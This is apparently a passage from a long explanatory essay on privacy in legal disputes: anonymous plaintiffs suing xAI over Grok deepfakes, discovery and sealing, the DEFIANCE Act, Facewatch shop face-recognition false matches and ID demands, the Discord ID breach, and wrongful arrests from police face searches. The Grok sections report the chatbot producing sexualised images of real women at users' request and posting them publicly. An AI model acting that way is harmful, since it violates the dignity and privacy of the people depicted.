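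Using one's name early in a dispute can make it harder to withhold later. Bloomberg Government's *DLA Piper Accuser Denied Pseudonym for Sexual Battery Claims* reports that a judge denied a lawyer a pseudonym partly because the lawyer had earlier sought a restraining order under her real name and had not asked the court to seal the file. Someone frightened enough to need a restraining order may not be thinking about a lawsuit a year later. A removal notice sent privately to a platform should hurt a later request for a pseudonym less, because it is not a public court record.

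Judges can also reconsider whether a plaintiff may use a pseudonym. In *H.C v. Roblox Corporation* (2025), the Northern District of California allowed pseudonyms but left the question open until the defendants appeared. A plaintiff in that position has to decide whether to sue before she knows whether she can stay anonymous.

### What the defendant can still learn

A pseudonym keeps a plaintiff's name from the public but usually not from the company she is suing. Under Rule 26 of the federal rules, each side can demand material from the other before trial if it is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. American lawyers call this exchange of evidence discovery. It can cost a plaintiff far more privacy than the complaint did, and what she claims largely determines what the other side can ask for. The first Grok plaintiff's allegations could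 lead to requests like these:

| What she alleges | What xAI could request | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Severe emotional distress | Medical and therapy records | Earlier illnesses, family conflicts, medication |
| About five hours of unpaid absence from work | Attendance and pay records | Other absences, disciplinary history |
| Telling people that the picture was fake | Messages to friends and colleagues | The rest of those conversations |
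| Alteration of a photograph she had posted | The original file | Where and when she took it |

The last request could become more intrusive because defamation concerns false statements, which makes it relevant whether the picture is fake. A removal notice does not have to show that. In her case, the clothed original should be enough to prove it, but a woman whose deepfake had no identifiable original might face questions about her actual body.

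A search for relevant messages can extend to all of a plaintiff's devices and accounts. A *Joint Status Report* (2026) from an unrelated federal suit describes a dispute over the devices and accounts that might hold a plaintiff's texts and emails. Her certification had left out her work computer, and nobody had yet accessed her iCloud account. In a deepfake case, a phone backup might contain a few dozen messages about the deepfake and ten years of unrelated ones.

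Therapy records have some protection. Where state law governs a claim, federal courts generally apply the state's rules on privilege. California lets patients keep conversations with a psychotherapist confidential, except when they concern a mental or emotional condition that the patient has made an issue in the case. In *In re Lifschutz* (1970), the state's Supreme Court limited that exception to the specific conditions the patient had raised. If a plaintiff claims severe distress, xAI can argue that notes about her anxiety are relevant, and it can ask the judge under Rule 35 to order a mental examination by its own expert. She may be able to keep more of her records private by claiming only ordinary distress, but she would then probably recover less.

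Fixed compensation reduces this pressure because the plaintiff does not have to document her losses. The first Grok plaintiff relies partly on a California law against the commercial use of a person's likeness, which provides at least $750 without proof of greater loss. That is not much for a picture that she says caused her severe distress, so she has a strong incentive to claim a larger sum and accept questions about her losses.

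xAI already had information about its opponents before any such exchange. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI asked Pitts to send the case there. According to KQED, it argued that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts through June. To make that argument, xAI presumably had to connect the pseudonyms to accounts and look at their activity. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown that their clients agreed to the terms. They added that the terms in force when New Jersey Doe joined had no clause binding him to later versions. Even that reply put another detail about him into the public record.

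xAI also wanted to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings. In September 2026 the judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. A transfer could have reopened the question of names, because a judge in Texas could have reconsidered the pseudonyms under a different appeals court's precedents. Other Grok plaintiffs have had mixed results on this point. In August another San José judge kept a privacy suit in California because xAI had not given users conspicuous notice of its terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. A month earlier, a judge in New York had declined to halt the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude pictures, as described in Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

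### Protective orders and sealed files

Under Rule 26(c), a party who shows good cause can obtain a protective order for private material. The order can forbid certain questions, restrict who may see a document or confine the document's use to the lawsuit. In an unrelated case, the District of South Carolina's *Order and Opinion* granted a plaintiff a pseudonym and a protective order that limited disclosure of her name to defence lawyers and the court. A similar order would be difficult to apply to xAI, because its staff may need to search for a plaintiff's account to find out what Grok did. A workable version might name the few employees allowed to run the search and forbid them to use the results for anything else.

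Protective orders govern what the parties exchange, but the parties later file much of that material as exhibits. To keep an exhibit out of the public file, a party has to ask the judge to seal it. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" for sealing documents attached to motions that could decide a case, a higher standard than the good cause needed for a protective order. Lawyers can often meet that standard by asking to seal only the image and black out identifying details, which leaves the legal argument public.

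A lawyer can also reveal a name by mistake at a hearing. Two days before the hearing on xAI's requests, the plaintiffs asked Pitts to close the courtroom for any argument that would reveal an identity or discuss sealed exhibits. Closing the courtroom restricts the public more than a pseudonym does, because it keeps people from hearing part of the argument. If the lawyers agreed beforehand to refer to exhibits by number, they would protect most of the same information and the courtroom could stay open.

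The company's lawyers will still read and remember material covered by a protective order, so the order does little for a plaintiff who dreads anyone reading it. The order also depends on the recipients keeping the material secure. If a therapist's notes leak, a judge can punish whoever leaked them but can't make the notes private again.

### Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's suit under her own name

Not every plaintiff asks for anonymity. On 18 November 2026 Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in the same federal court under her own name (case 5:26-cv-14072). Her allegations are unproven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says that users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok posted the results beneath it. Some allegedly showed her in bikinis or lingerie, and one without her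 hijab.

She says when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She went to the police around 3 January, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. Some images were allegedly still public on 20 March.

A pseudonym would probably have protected her less than it protects the first Grok plaintiff. She is a public figure, the pictures appeared under her own post, and her claim depends partly on her religious identity. Removing every detail that could identify her would have meant omitting much of the alleged injury from the complaint. Suing under her own name also lets her speak about the case without worrying that an interview will identify her.

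But the suit could reveal more than her name. Because she claims emotional distress, xAI may seek some of the same medical records and messages it could seek from an anonymous plaintiff. If xAI disputed how closely the altered picture resembled her, a real photograph of her without her hijab would be relevant, but supplying one would expose her in much the same way as the picture she is suing over. A judge could avoid this by accepting the face and the original post as sufficient proof that the picture depicts her.

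She also relies on a California statute about digitally created sexual material, which lets her seek either her actual losses or a sum set by law. Bot Mutiny reports that she seeks between $1,500 and $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendants acted with malice. Those amounts could make it worthwhile to sue without offering medical evidence, though Al-Khatahtbeh has not taken that route because she also brings separate claims for distress.

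### The DEFIANCE Act and the EU directive

In the United States, a bill called the DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or share them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, after which it still needed House approval and the president's signature. It would set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, so a plaintiff could seek substantial compensation without documenting her distress.

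The bill would expressly authorise judges to allow pseudonyms, to require the parties to redact identifying details or file documents under seal, and to issue protective orders for the exchange of evidence. A protective order could keep the deepfake in the court's custody so that the defendant's lawyers would not hold copies. Judges already have most of these powers, and the bill provides only that they "may" use them, so a plaintiff would still have to file before learning whether she could remain anonymous. She would have more certainty under a rule that kept her name out of public filings unless the defendant showed a specific need for it.

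The European Union has addressed evidence about victims' private lives more directly, but only in criminal cases. Article 5 of Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise making and publishing deepfakes that show a person in sexually explicit activities without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause them serious harm. Under Article 20, criminal courts may admit evidence about a victim's past sexual conduct, or related aspects of her private life, only if it is relevant and necessary. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

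If the teacher's forger stood trial in a member state applying these rules, his lawyer could not bring up her sexual history merely to embarrass her. But Article 20 does not clearly cover private material unrelated to sexual conduct, such as her bank records or a diagnosis of depression, and it does not apply if she sues for compensation in a civil court. The closest American rule, Rule 412 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, restricts evidence of a victim's other sexual behaviour, including in civil cases involving alleged sexual misconduct, though a judge would have to decide whether generating a deepfake counts. Rule 412 also governs what a court may admit as evidence, not what the parties may demand from each other before trial. Without a protective order, the company's lawyers might read about a plaintiff's past relationships even if the jury never heard of them.

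## Sending identity papers to dispute a face scan

A shopper who wants to dispute a face recognition alert usually starts by emailing a company, which decides for itself what proof to ask for. Someone who sues over a deepfake, by contrast, can ask a judge to limit what the other side sees.

On 27 January 2026, three staff at Warren Rajah's local Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told the data strategist to leave and took his shopping. They pointed to a sign about face recognition but did not say what he was supposed to have done. According to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*, the staff had confused him with a listed offender who was in the store at the same time. This was a false match, a term that covers both a wrong result from the software and a person's misreading of a correct one.

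The system came from Facewatch, a British company that compares the faces of people entering shops with a database of people whom shops have reported for crimes. Rajah had to take the matter up with Facewatch himself, and it asked for his photograph and a copy of his passport. It then told him he was not on its database. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Both companies said the technology had worked and staff had approached the wrong person.

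Because of a mistake by the shop's staff, Rajah sent his passport to a company that had no record of him. The staff could have compared his face with the picture in the alert again, without his having to disclose anything more. Once he had left, the question went to people who had never seen him. Facewatch's business model encourages shops to pass disputes on in this way. The company acts as the data controller, the organisation that data protection law holds responsible for personal data. *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* (Salivio, 2026) reports that it tells retailers this spares them from handling data rights themselves.

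Facewatch treats the question "do you hold data about me?" as a subject access request, and it said in Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* that by law it "must first verify the identity" of whoever asks. It also said that it deletes the identity documents immediately and uses them for nothing else. Its privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, makes the same promise about proof of identity but lets the company keep other data from an access request for up to six years. Facewatch should therefore have deleted Rajah's passport, but until early 2032 it may still have a record that he asked whether it listed him as a suspect.

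### Other shoppers

Unlike Rajah, some of the other shoppers were on the list. In April 2025 staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused Byron Long, 66, of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's camera footage showed him paying for it. B&M offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that the footage was due for deletion three days after staff confronted him. Long says he could not have proved his innocence without it.

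Long's rebuttal evidence belonged to the shop, so he gave up very little privacy by using it. Deleting footage quickly protects everybody else who walks past the camera, but it also destroys this kind of evidence. Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, whereas an organisation normally has a month to answer an access request. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim. To use it, a shopper has to know which visit the accusation concerns, and she may not find that out until her access request is answered.

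In February 2026, security staff at a Home Bargains store asked Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, to leave, as Carroll (2026) recounts in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recording telling him to send an email. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), he learned only through an access request that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

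An old accusation is harder to rebut. *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes a woman wrongly listed as having stolen a pair of shoes the year before. By the time she was flagged, the shop had probably deleted its footage, and she might have had to find an old receipt or her phone's location history for that day. The group also publicised the case of Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer whom staff at a Budgens shop wrongly identified as a shoplifter.

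On 6 August 2026, managers at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich told Matt Arnold, 46, to leave because of an incident earlier that week. He had already scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch says it sent a correct alert and the store mishandled it. Facewatch stopped sending alerts to the store while Sainsbury's reviewed what had happened.

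It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, called three cases raised by the Guardian "extremely rare" compared with the more than 500,000 alerts the company sends each year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. But those three are only the cases that reached a newspaper. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) says that 21 wrongly flagged people had been in contact with the group over the previous year, a number that leaves out anyone who was embarrassed and told nobody. People who refuse to send a passport may also never find out whether there was a mistake to report.

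The same article cites a former security guard who said shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". If that is right, better face matching would not help those people, because the system would be recognising them correctly.

### What the 99.98% figure measures

Sainsbury's and Facewatch both answer complaints by saying the system is 99.98% accurate. Facewatch says two algorithms and then a human reviewer check each match, and that the figure describes accuracy before it sends an alert to the shop. The figure therefore excludes what staff do with the alert, which is where Facewatch says the Rajah and Arnold cases went wrong. It also excludes whether the shop's original report was true, so a correct match of Long would count as accurate even if the report about Long was false.

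Facewatch's description also doesn't make clear what the 0.02% is a percentage of. (Arnold put the error rate at 0.2%, which is ten times too high.) Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025* gives a total of 516,739 alerts for the year. If the percentage refers to alerts, about 100 of those would be wrong. If it refers to all the faces scanned, and the cameras scan, say, ten million faces a week, there would be 2,000 wrong alerts a week, about a fifth of the roughly 9,900 that Facewatch sent in an average week. The first reading is much more favourable to Facewatch and may well be right, but a shopper can't tell from the figure alone.

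Police guidance in England and Wales uses more precise measures. The College of Policing's *Terminology* page defines a true recognition rate, the share of listed people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags, and a false alert rate. Police measure the first by putting people on a test list and sending them past the camera. The College also distinguishes the technology's accuracy from "application accuracy", which includes its users' decisions. Rajah's ejection would count as a failure of application accuracy even if the software made no mistake.

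According to its privacy notice, Facewatch sends an alert when two faces are at least 99% similar or when one of its analysts considers them a match. The similarity score measures how alike two templates are, which are sets of numbers that describe the faces. It is easily mistaken for the probability that both faces belong to the same person, which also depends on how many listed people walk into the shop.

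### When an organisation may ask for identification

Two provisions of the GDPR are relevant to what Facewatch asked Rajah to send. Article 12(6) allows an organisation with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity to ask for the additional information necessary to confirm it. Under Article 11(2), an organisation that can show it is unable to identify the person in its data must tell them so if possible. Several rights, including access, rectification and erasure, then do not apply unless the person supplies enough information to be identified.

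Facewatch could use the photograph to search its records for Rajah, which is the problem Article 11(2) deals with. It wanted the passport to confirm that the sender was Rajah, which falls under Article 12(6).

Facewatch says the law obliges it to verify everyone, which is partly right because an organisation must keep personal data secure. But Article 12(6) permits a request for more information and does not prescribe a passport. Facewatch has better grounds for doubt than many companies, because shoppers have no account or password with it and email from addresses it has never seen. That seems enough to justify some check on most requests, though not necessarily a full copy of a passport.

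The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets these rules in its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*. It considers requiring an identity document disproportionate when the person has already logged in to an account, and says that copying an identity card is generally not an appropriate way to authenticate someone, even though hotels and banks often do it. *All you need to know about the right of access*, a summary by the law firm Timelex, says that an organisation may ask for a copy only when doing so is strictly necessary, suitable and consistent with national law. The requester should also be able to black out details the organisation does not need.

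A company that says it is following the GDPR by demanding identification from everyone may therefore be violating it. Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* gives this warning about general policies and adds that asking for a passport may breach data minimisation when a less intrusive check, such as a verification email, would work. An email to Rajah would have shown only that he controlled the address he had written from. It would have been much stronger evidence of his identity if Facewatch had already connected that address to him.

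Lauradoux and Santos (2022), in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, told the EDPB that national data protection authorities themselves gave differing advice on verification and asked for disproportionate or unnecessary documents.

The EDPB's guidance does not bind organisations in the United Kingdom, but the UK GDPR has its own versions of Articles 11 and 12. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, also expects checks to be proportionate. North West Ambulance Service requires people to send a passport or driving licence and a recent utility bill, or listed alternatives, before their request can proceed. Bedford Borough Council's *ID requirements data protection act requests* lists a wider range of acceptable documents, including a benefit statement, and states that the one-month deadline may pause when the council needs further papers. A benefit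 statement may suit someone who has no passport, but it also discloses that she claims benefits.

According to SmarterArticles, the ICO told Facewatch in 2022 that the company had breached data protection law in eight respects, but took no enforcement action. In July 2026, the regulator described a "high bar" for face recognition in public places in *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime*, partly because of the risk of wrongly identifying someone.

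### Forged access requests

There is good evidence that, without identity checks, impostors can use data protection law to obtain other people's data. In 2019 James Pavur sent access requests to about 150 organisations in the name of his fiancée, Casey Knerr, with her consent. Their paper, *GDPArrrrr*, reports that roughly a quarter of the organisations that held data about her released it without properly checking who was asking.

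*Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) reviews several studies in which other researchers repeated the exercise with different tricks, and reports that they obtained other people's data in many cases. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy research, found that persuasion led between 2% and 6% of companies to accept weaker proof than they had first requested. The survey also notes that organisations can make the opposite error and deny someone their right of access by rejecting a genuine request.

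Without an identity check, a suspicious employer could take a job applicant's photograph from social media, send it to Facewatch under her name and learn whether any shop has accused her of theft. She could lose the job even if the accusation were false, so she has as much reason as anyone to want Facewatch to check who is asking.

But these experiments are better evidence for careful checks than for requiring passport copies. Someone who lives with the affected person can often photograph her passport while she is out, and a violent partner is among the people most likely to try. The 2022 paper also warns that a government that issues identity documents can produce one in a dissident's name and use it to request the dissident's data from an online service. Requiring a passport copy would not stop that government, but honest requesters would still have to hand one over.

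### Searching a face database without a face

Each entry in Facewatch's database contains a photograph, the date and a summary of the alleged offence, and a name if the shop knows it. SmarterArticles takes this description from Big Brother Watch's 2022 complaint to the ICO. Shop staff seldom know a shoplifter's name, so a search for "Warren Rajah" could miss an entry that showed his face. To rule out every entry, the company has to compare his face with the photographs it holds. Someone who objects to a face scan must therefore submit to another scan to learn the result of the first.

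Checking whether staff ejected the right shopper requires less personal information than checking whether that shopper has any entry in Facewatch's database. If the ejection has just happened, the store, date and time should be enough to find the alert staff acted on, and a manager could then compare it with the shop's own footage of the ejection. This would have cleared Rajah without a photograph or a passport. The check has to happen quickly, because Facewatch keeps alerts for only a few days, and it would not tell him whether he also appeared in an unrelated entry.

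| What the shopper sends | How it helps | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Store, date and time | Finds the alert behind an ejection | Where she was |
| A photograph of her face | Allows a search of the whole database | A face from which software can compute a template |
| A passport copy with only the portrait visible | Suggests that the photograph shows the sender | That she has a passport |
| A full passport copy | Adds a name to compare with any named entry | Her full name, date and place of birth, nationality and passport number |

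The third row seems enough for most requests. The portrait lets the company check that the sender has a document with the same face on it, but the passport number and place of birth don't help it find a shoplifting record. If Facewatch says it needs the name to address its reply, it could take that from the email.

The company could also ask the shopper for a new photograph of herself holding up a code it has just sent her. This was once fairly strong evidence that the sender was the person in the picture. It is weaker evidence now because an impostor can use an image generator to add the code to a photograph from social media. Alternatively, the shopper could show her face and passport to a manager in the store, so that nobody would need a copy. But some people would rather send a copy of their passport than return to a store that threw them out.

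Facewatch has a sound reason to ask everyone for identification. If it asked only when the search found something, Rajah would have received his answer without sending a passport, but the suspicious employer would also learn from the request that the applicant was on the list. Because the check applies to everyone, it is all the more important to keep it small.

### Correcting a false match

Finding the error does not always give the affected person a right to correction. In *How do we consider rights requests for biometric data?*, the ICO takes the view that nobody can demand rectification of a match that a system only suggests, because the suggestion is a statistical estimate, not a statement of fact. The right may apply to a mislabelled record, or to a decision or opinion that someone bases on the match. It also applies to inaccurate information on a watchlist.

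On this view, Long could have his entry corrected, but Rajah had no Facewatch entry to correct. If Sainsbury's had written in an incident log that staff removed a known offender, Rajah might have been able to have that corrected. The organisation must also tell anyone who received the watchlist about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty matters because Facewatch can use one shop's report to send alerts to other shops nearby.

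The GDPR also gives people a right to contest automated decisions, but Facewatch says in its notice that this right does not apply because humans are meaningfully involved in its process. In Rajah's case, that human involvement was what went wrong, so it gave him no protection.

New Zealand has more detailed rules on what should happen after a false match. Rule 7 of its Biometric Processing Privacy Code gives people a right to ask for corrections to their biometric information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner illustrates it with a shop that uses face recognition to spot previously violent customers. If the shop put the wrong person on the list, it must remove that person's biometric information completely. If the person was never on the list and the system merely mistook her for someone who was, the shop must consider two changes:

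- adding a note about past false matches, which staff will see the next time the system flags the listed person
- making a new template of the listed person from a better picture, if a poor one contributed to the mistake

The regulator adds that the shop should consider raising its match threshold, strengthening staff review of alerts, or deleting the listed person's biometric information if the photograph isn't good enough to prevent further mistakes.

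This would suit someone who closely resembles a listed offender. Under the ICO's approach, she may have nothing to rectify and could face the same accusation every week. Under New Zealand's guidance, her complaint is a reason to fix the system, and most of the changes require nothing more from her. The note is an exception if a shop handles it badly. A line of text such as "often confused with another customer" would reveal little, but attaching her photograph would put an innocent person's face into the watchlist system.

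### The Discord breach

People who fear sending a company their passport mostly worry about what will happen to the copy. In October 2025, the messaging platform Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed identity documents that users had sent to dispute decisions about their age.

Earlier that year Discord had begun testing software that estimates a user's age from a face scan. Users could also prove their age with an identity document. Suppose a 24-year-old who looks much younger chooses the scan because she does not want to send her driving licence. If the software classifies her as a child, she may still have to send the licence to appeal.

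Discord announced the breach on 3 October and blamed an outside customer support company. At first it spoke of "a small number" of identity images. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that Discord said on 8 October that the breach may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos, which the vendor had used "to review age-related appeals". The attackers also obtained names, email addresses, usernames and support messages, so a stolen licence photo could come with the owner's account name and her explanation of why the platform had got her age wrong.

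The attackers claimed to have 2.1 million government IDs and data on 5.5 million users, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Discord said that they had inflated the numbers to extort money. Different ways of counting can hardly explain the gap between 2.1 million IDs and Discord's figure of 70,000 people, because that would mean 30 images per person. Both sides had an interest in the number they gave, and the true figure remains uncertain. The support company, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems.

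It is also unclear how many of the 70,000 were disputing an automated estimate. Discord's phrase "age-related appeals" could include people whose accounts it had restricted for other reasons, such as a report from another user. The breach shows what can happen to documents sent in an appeal, but the 70,000 figure is not a count of the software's mistakes.

Discord had told users that it deleted scans of their identity documents upon verification, but this promise did not protect people who contested the result of a face scan. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* suggests why so many documents were still stored. Discord used a specialist company, Veratad, to validate identity documents, but the breach affected only people who had dealt with Discord's Customer Support or Trust & Safety teams. Appeals apparently went through the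 support system, where an attachment can easily stay with the rest of the correspondence after an employee closes the case.

Biometric Update notes that none of the authorities behind the age rules required or recommended storing the documents. The final report of Australia's trial of age-checking technology had warned about excessive retention a month earlier. Discord might have wanted some record in case a user appealed again or a regulator asked why it had reversed a decision. A note with the date, the type of document and the words "over 18" would have been enough for both.

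After the breach, Discord said it had stopped working with the vendor. In February 2026 it said that its partners would delete identity documents quickly, in most cases immediately after confirming a user's age, and that video selfies for age estimates would stay on the user's device. Keeping the selfie on the device is an improvement, because an attacker cannot steal it from a company that never received it. Discord had made a similar promise about documents before the breach, so the value of the new one depends on whether it also covers papers that users send to support staff. If users could prove cryptographically that they are adults, companies would have much less personal data to delete.

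A shopper who disputes a face match has a similar problem with copies. In *Facial recognition support*, Big Brother Watch advises people to attach identification and a photograph of their face to separate emails to the shop and the face recognition company, since leaving them out will probably cause delay. It also suggests reminding both to delete the documents. The next step is a complaint to the ICO with copies of the correspondence. A shopper who forwards everything could have her passport in four mailboxes (her own, the shop's, the company's and the ICO's), and Facewatch's promise to delete it applies to only one of them.

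## Proving one was elsewhere after a false police face match

Someone jailed because of a false face match has much less choice about what to reveal than a shopper, who can refuse to send her passport to a face recognition company and buy her groceries elsewhere. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent 163 days in custody over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her at home.

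### How Fargo police came to charge Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and a fake US Army identity card to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo. A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) reports that police in West Fargo, a separate city, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face search service with billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. The search returned Lipps's Facebook profile as a possible match.

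West Fargo's investigator treated the result as a lead and declined to seek a warrant because nothing else connected Lipps to the thefts, according to the summary of her later lawsuit in WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Fargo detective Lucas Heck did seek one. Before that, according to a police file that a local television station obtained, the detective looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, then wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps told reporters that nobody from the department ever called to question her, according to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026).

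The photo on the card was a poor choice for the search because a thief can put anyone's face on a fake card. Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance images. Lipps alleges that the woman in the surveillance footage had a different build, features and tattoos.

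Most of the dates below come from a police timeline published in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026).

| Date | Event | Days in custody |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Fargo police send the case to the local prosecutor | – |
| 1 July | The prosecutor files charges and a judge issues a warrant | – |
| 14 July | US marshals arrest Lipps in Tennessee while she is babysitting | 0 |
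| 30 October | Lipps arrives at the jail in Fargo | 108 |
| 31 October | She first appears before a North Dakota court | 109 |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that may clear her | 151 |
| 19 December | Fargo police interview her for the first time | 158 |
| 24 December | Prosecutors dismiss the charges and the jail releases her | 163 |

The best figure for her detention is 163 days, or five months and ten days, though news reports range from five to six months. WIVK dates the arrest to 11 July, but the police timeline gives 14 July, which also fits InForum's count of 108 days in Tennessee. The police timeline dates her release to 23 December, while her lawsuit and most reports give 24 December.

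The false match may not explain all 108 days she was held in Tennessee. She was legally a fugitive and could not get bail, but her complaint also mentions alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, which Tennessee had to resolve before sending her north. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) repeats this detail, so contesting the match also brought her earlier criminal record into the national news.

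### The records that cleared her

Lipps's court-appointed lawyer in Tennessee handled only the extradition, and she learned that she would have to go to North Dakota to fight the charges. Jay Greenwood, the lawyer appointed for her there, immediately asked for her bank records. They showed her depositing Social Security cheques, buying a pizza, buying cigarettes at a petrol station and paying for an Uber Eats delivery around the time of the frauds, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo.

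Lipps was free within 12 days of Greenwood telling the prosecutor about the evidence. Eric Rice, another of Lipps's lawyers, said he did not know why the information had taken months to reach the state, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Zibolski said his department learned only on 5 December that she was in custody. But six Fargo detectives had received notice of her arrest in July, according to an email reported in Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*.

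Lipps sued Fargo and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski had earlier argued that the prosecutor and a judge both reviewed the case and found probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest warrant requires. That describes the procedure fairly, but the review depended on the information Heck supplied. Lipps alleges that Heck did not disclose that the match came from the fake ID, according to Carmenaty's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (2026).

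### Why a search returns look-alikes

A police face search usually produces a candidate list, a ranking of the people in a database who look most like the person in the picture. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software converts the picture into a numerical template.
2. It compares this template with the template of every stored picture and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It sorts the stored pictures by score and returns the highest, sometimes leaving out any below a set threshold.
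4. A person reviews the results.

Some picture always scores highest in a face search, even when the culprit is not in the database. The top candidate is then the stranger who looks most like the culprit. Requiring a minimum score can leave the candidate list empty, but this becomes less likely as the database grows. If a database holds *N* strangers and each has a probability *q* of reaching that score, a search will return *Nq* strangers on average. With a *q* of one in a million, a search of 100,000 people would usually return no strangers, while a search of one billion would return about a thousand.

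Searching a large database also turns up people who live far from the crime. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) represents Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent months in jail in Maryland, where she had never been, after another false match. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* puts the number of people in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested this way by June 2026 at 15, which may include Williams. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell judges or defence lawyers that they used the software.

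The detective's comparison of Lipps's photographs with the suspect was weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software had selected her for that resemblance. An innocent candidate would probably pass the same test. If fingerprints had led police to her, a strong resemblance would have been valuable further evidence. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that a wrong match will be to someone who looks like the suspect, which "taints the rest of the investigation". An eyewitness who picks the candidate out of a set of photographs may be misled by the same resemblance. The ACLU (2024) made this argument in a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested for a carjacking.

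### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the need for corroboration

In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, who denies wrongdoing.

On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the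 warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling helps Lipps, but perhaps not by much. A judge in North Dakota does not have to follow it, and at this stage Meredith was deciding only whether Osorio's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Fargo can also argue that Heck corroborated its match by looking at her licence and social media. That argument depends on whether a second judgement that two faces look alike counts as corroboration, and for the reasons above it probably shouldn't.

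By contrast, a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's suit in 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, although the judge found her arrest and ten hours in jail, while eight months pregnant, "troubling for many reasons" (Michigan Public, 2025). A witness had also picked her from a photo line-up. If courts accept such an identification as corroboration, police will easily satisfy the Kentucky rule.

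### Alvi Choudhury's work meetings

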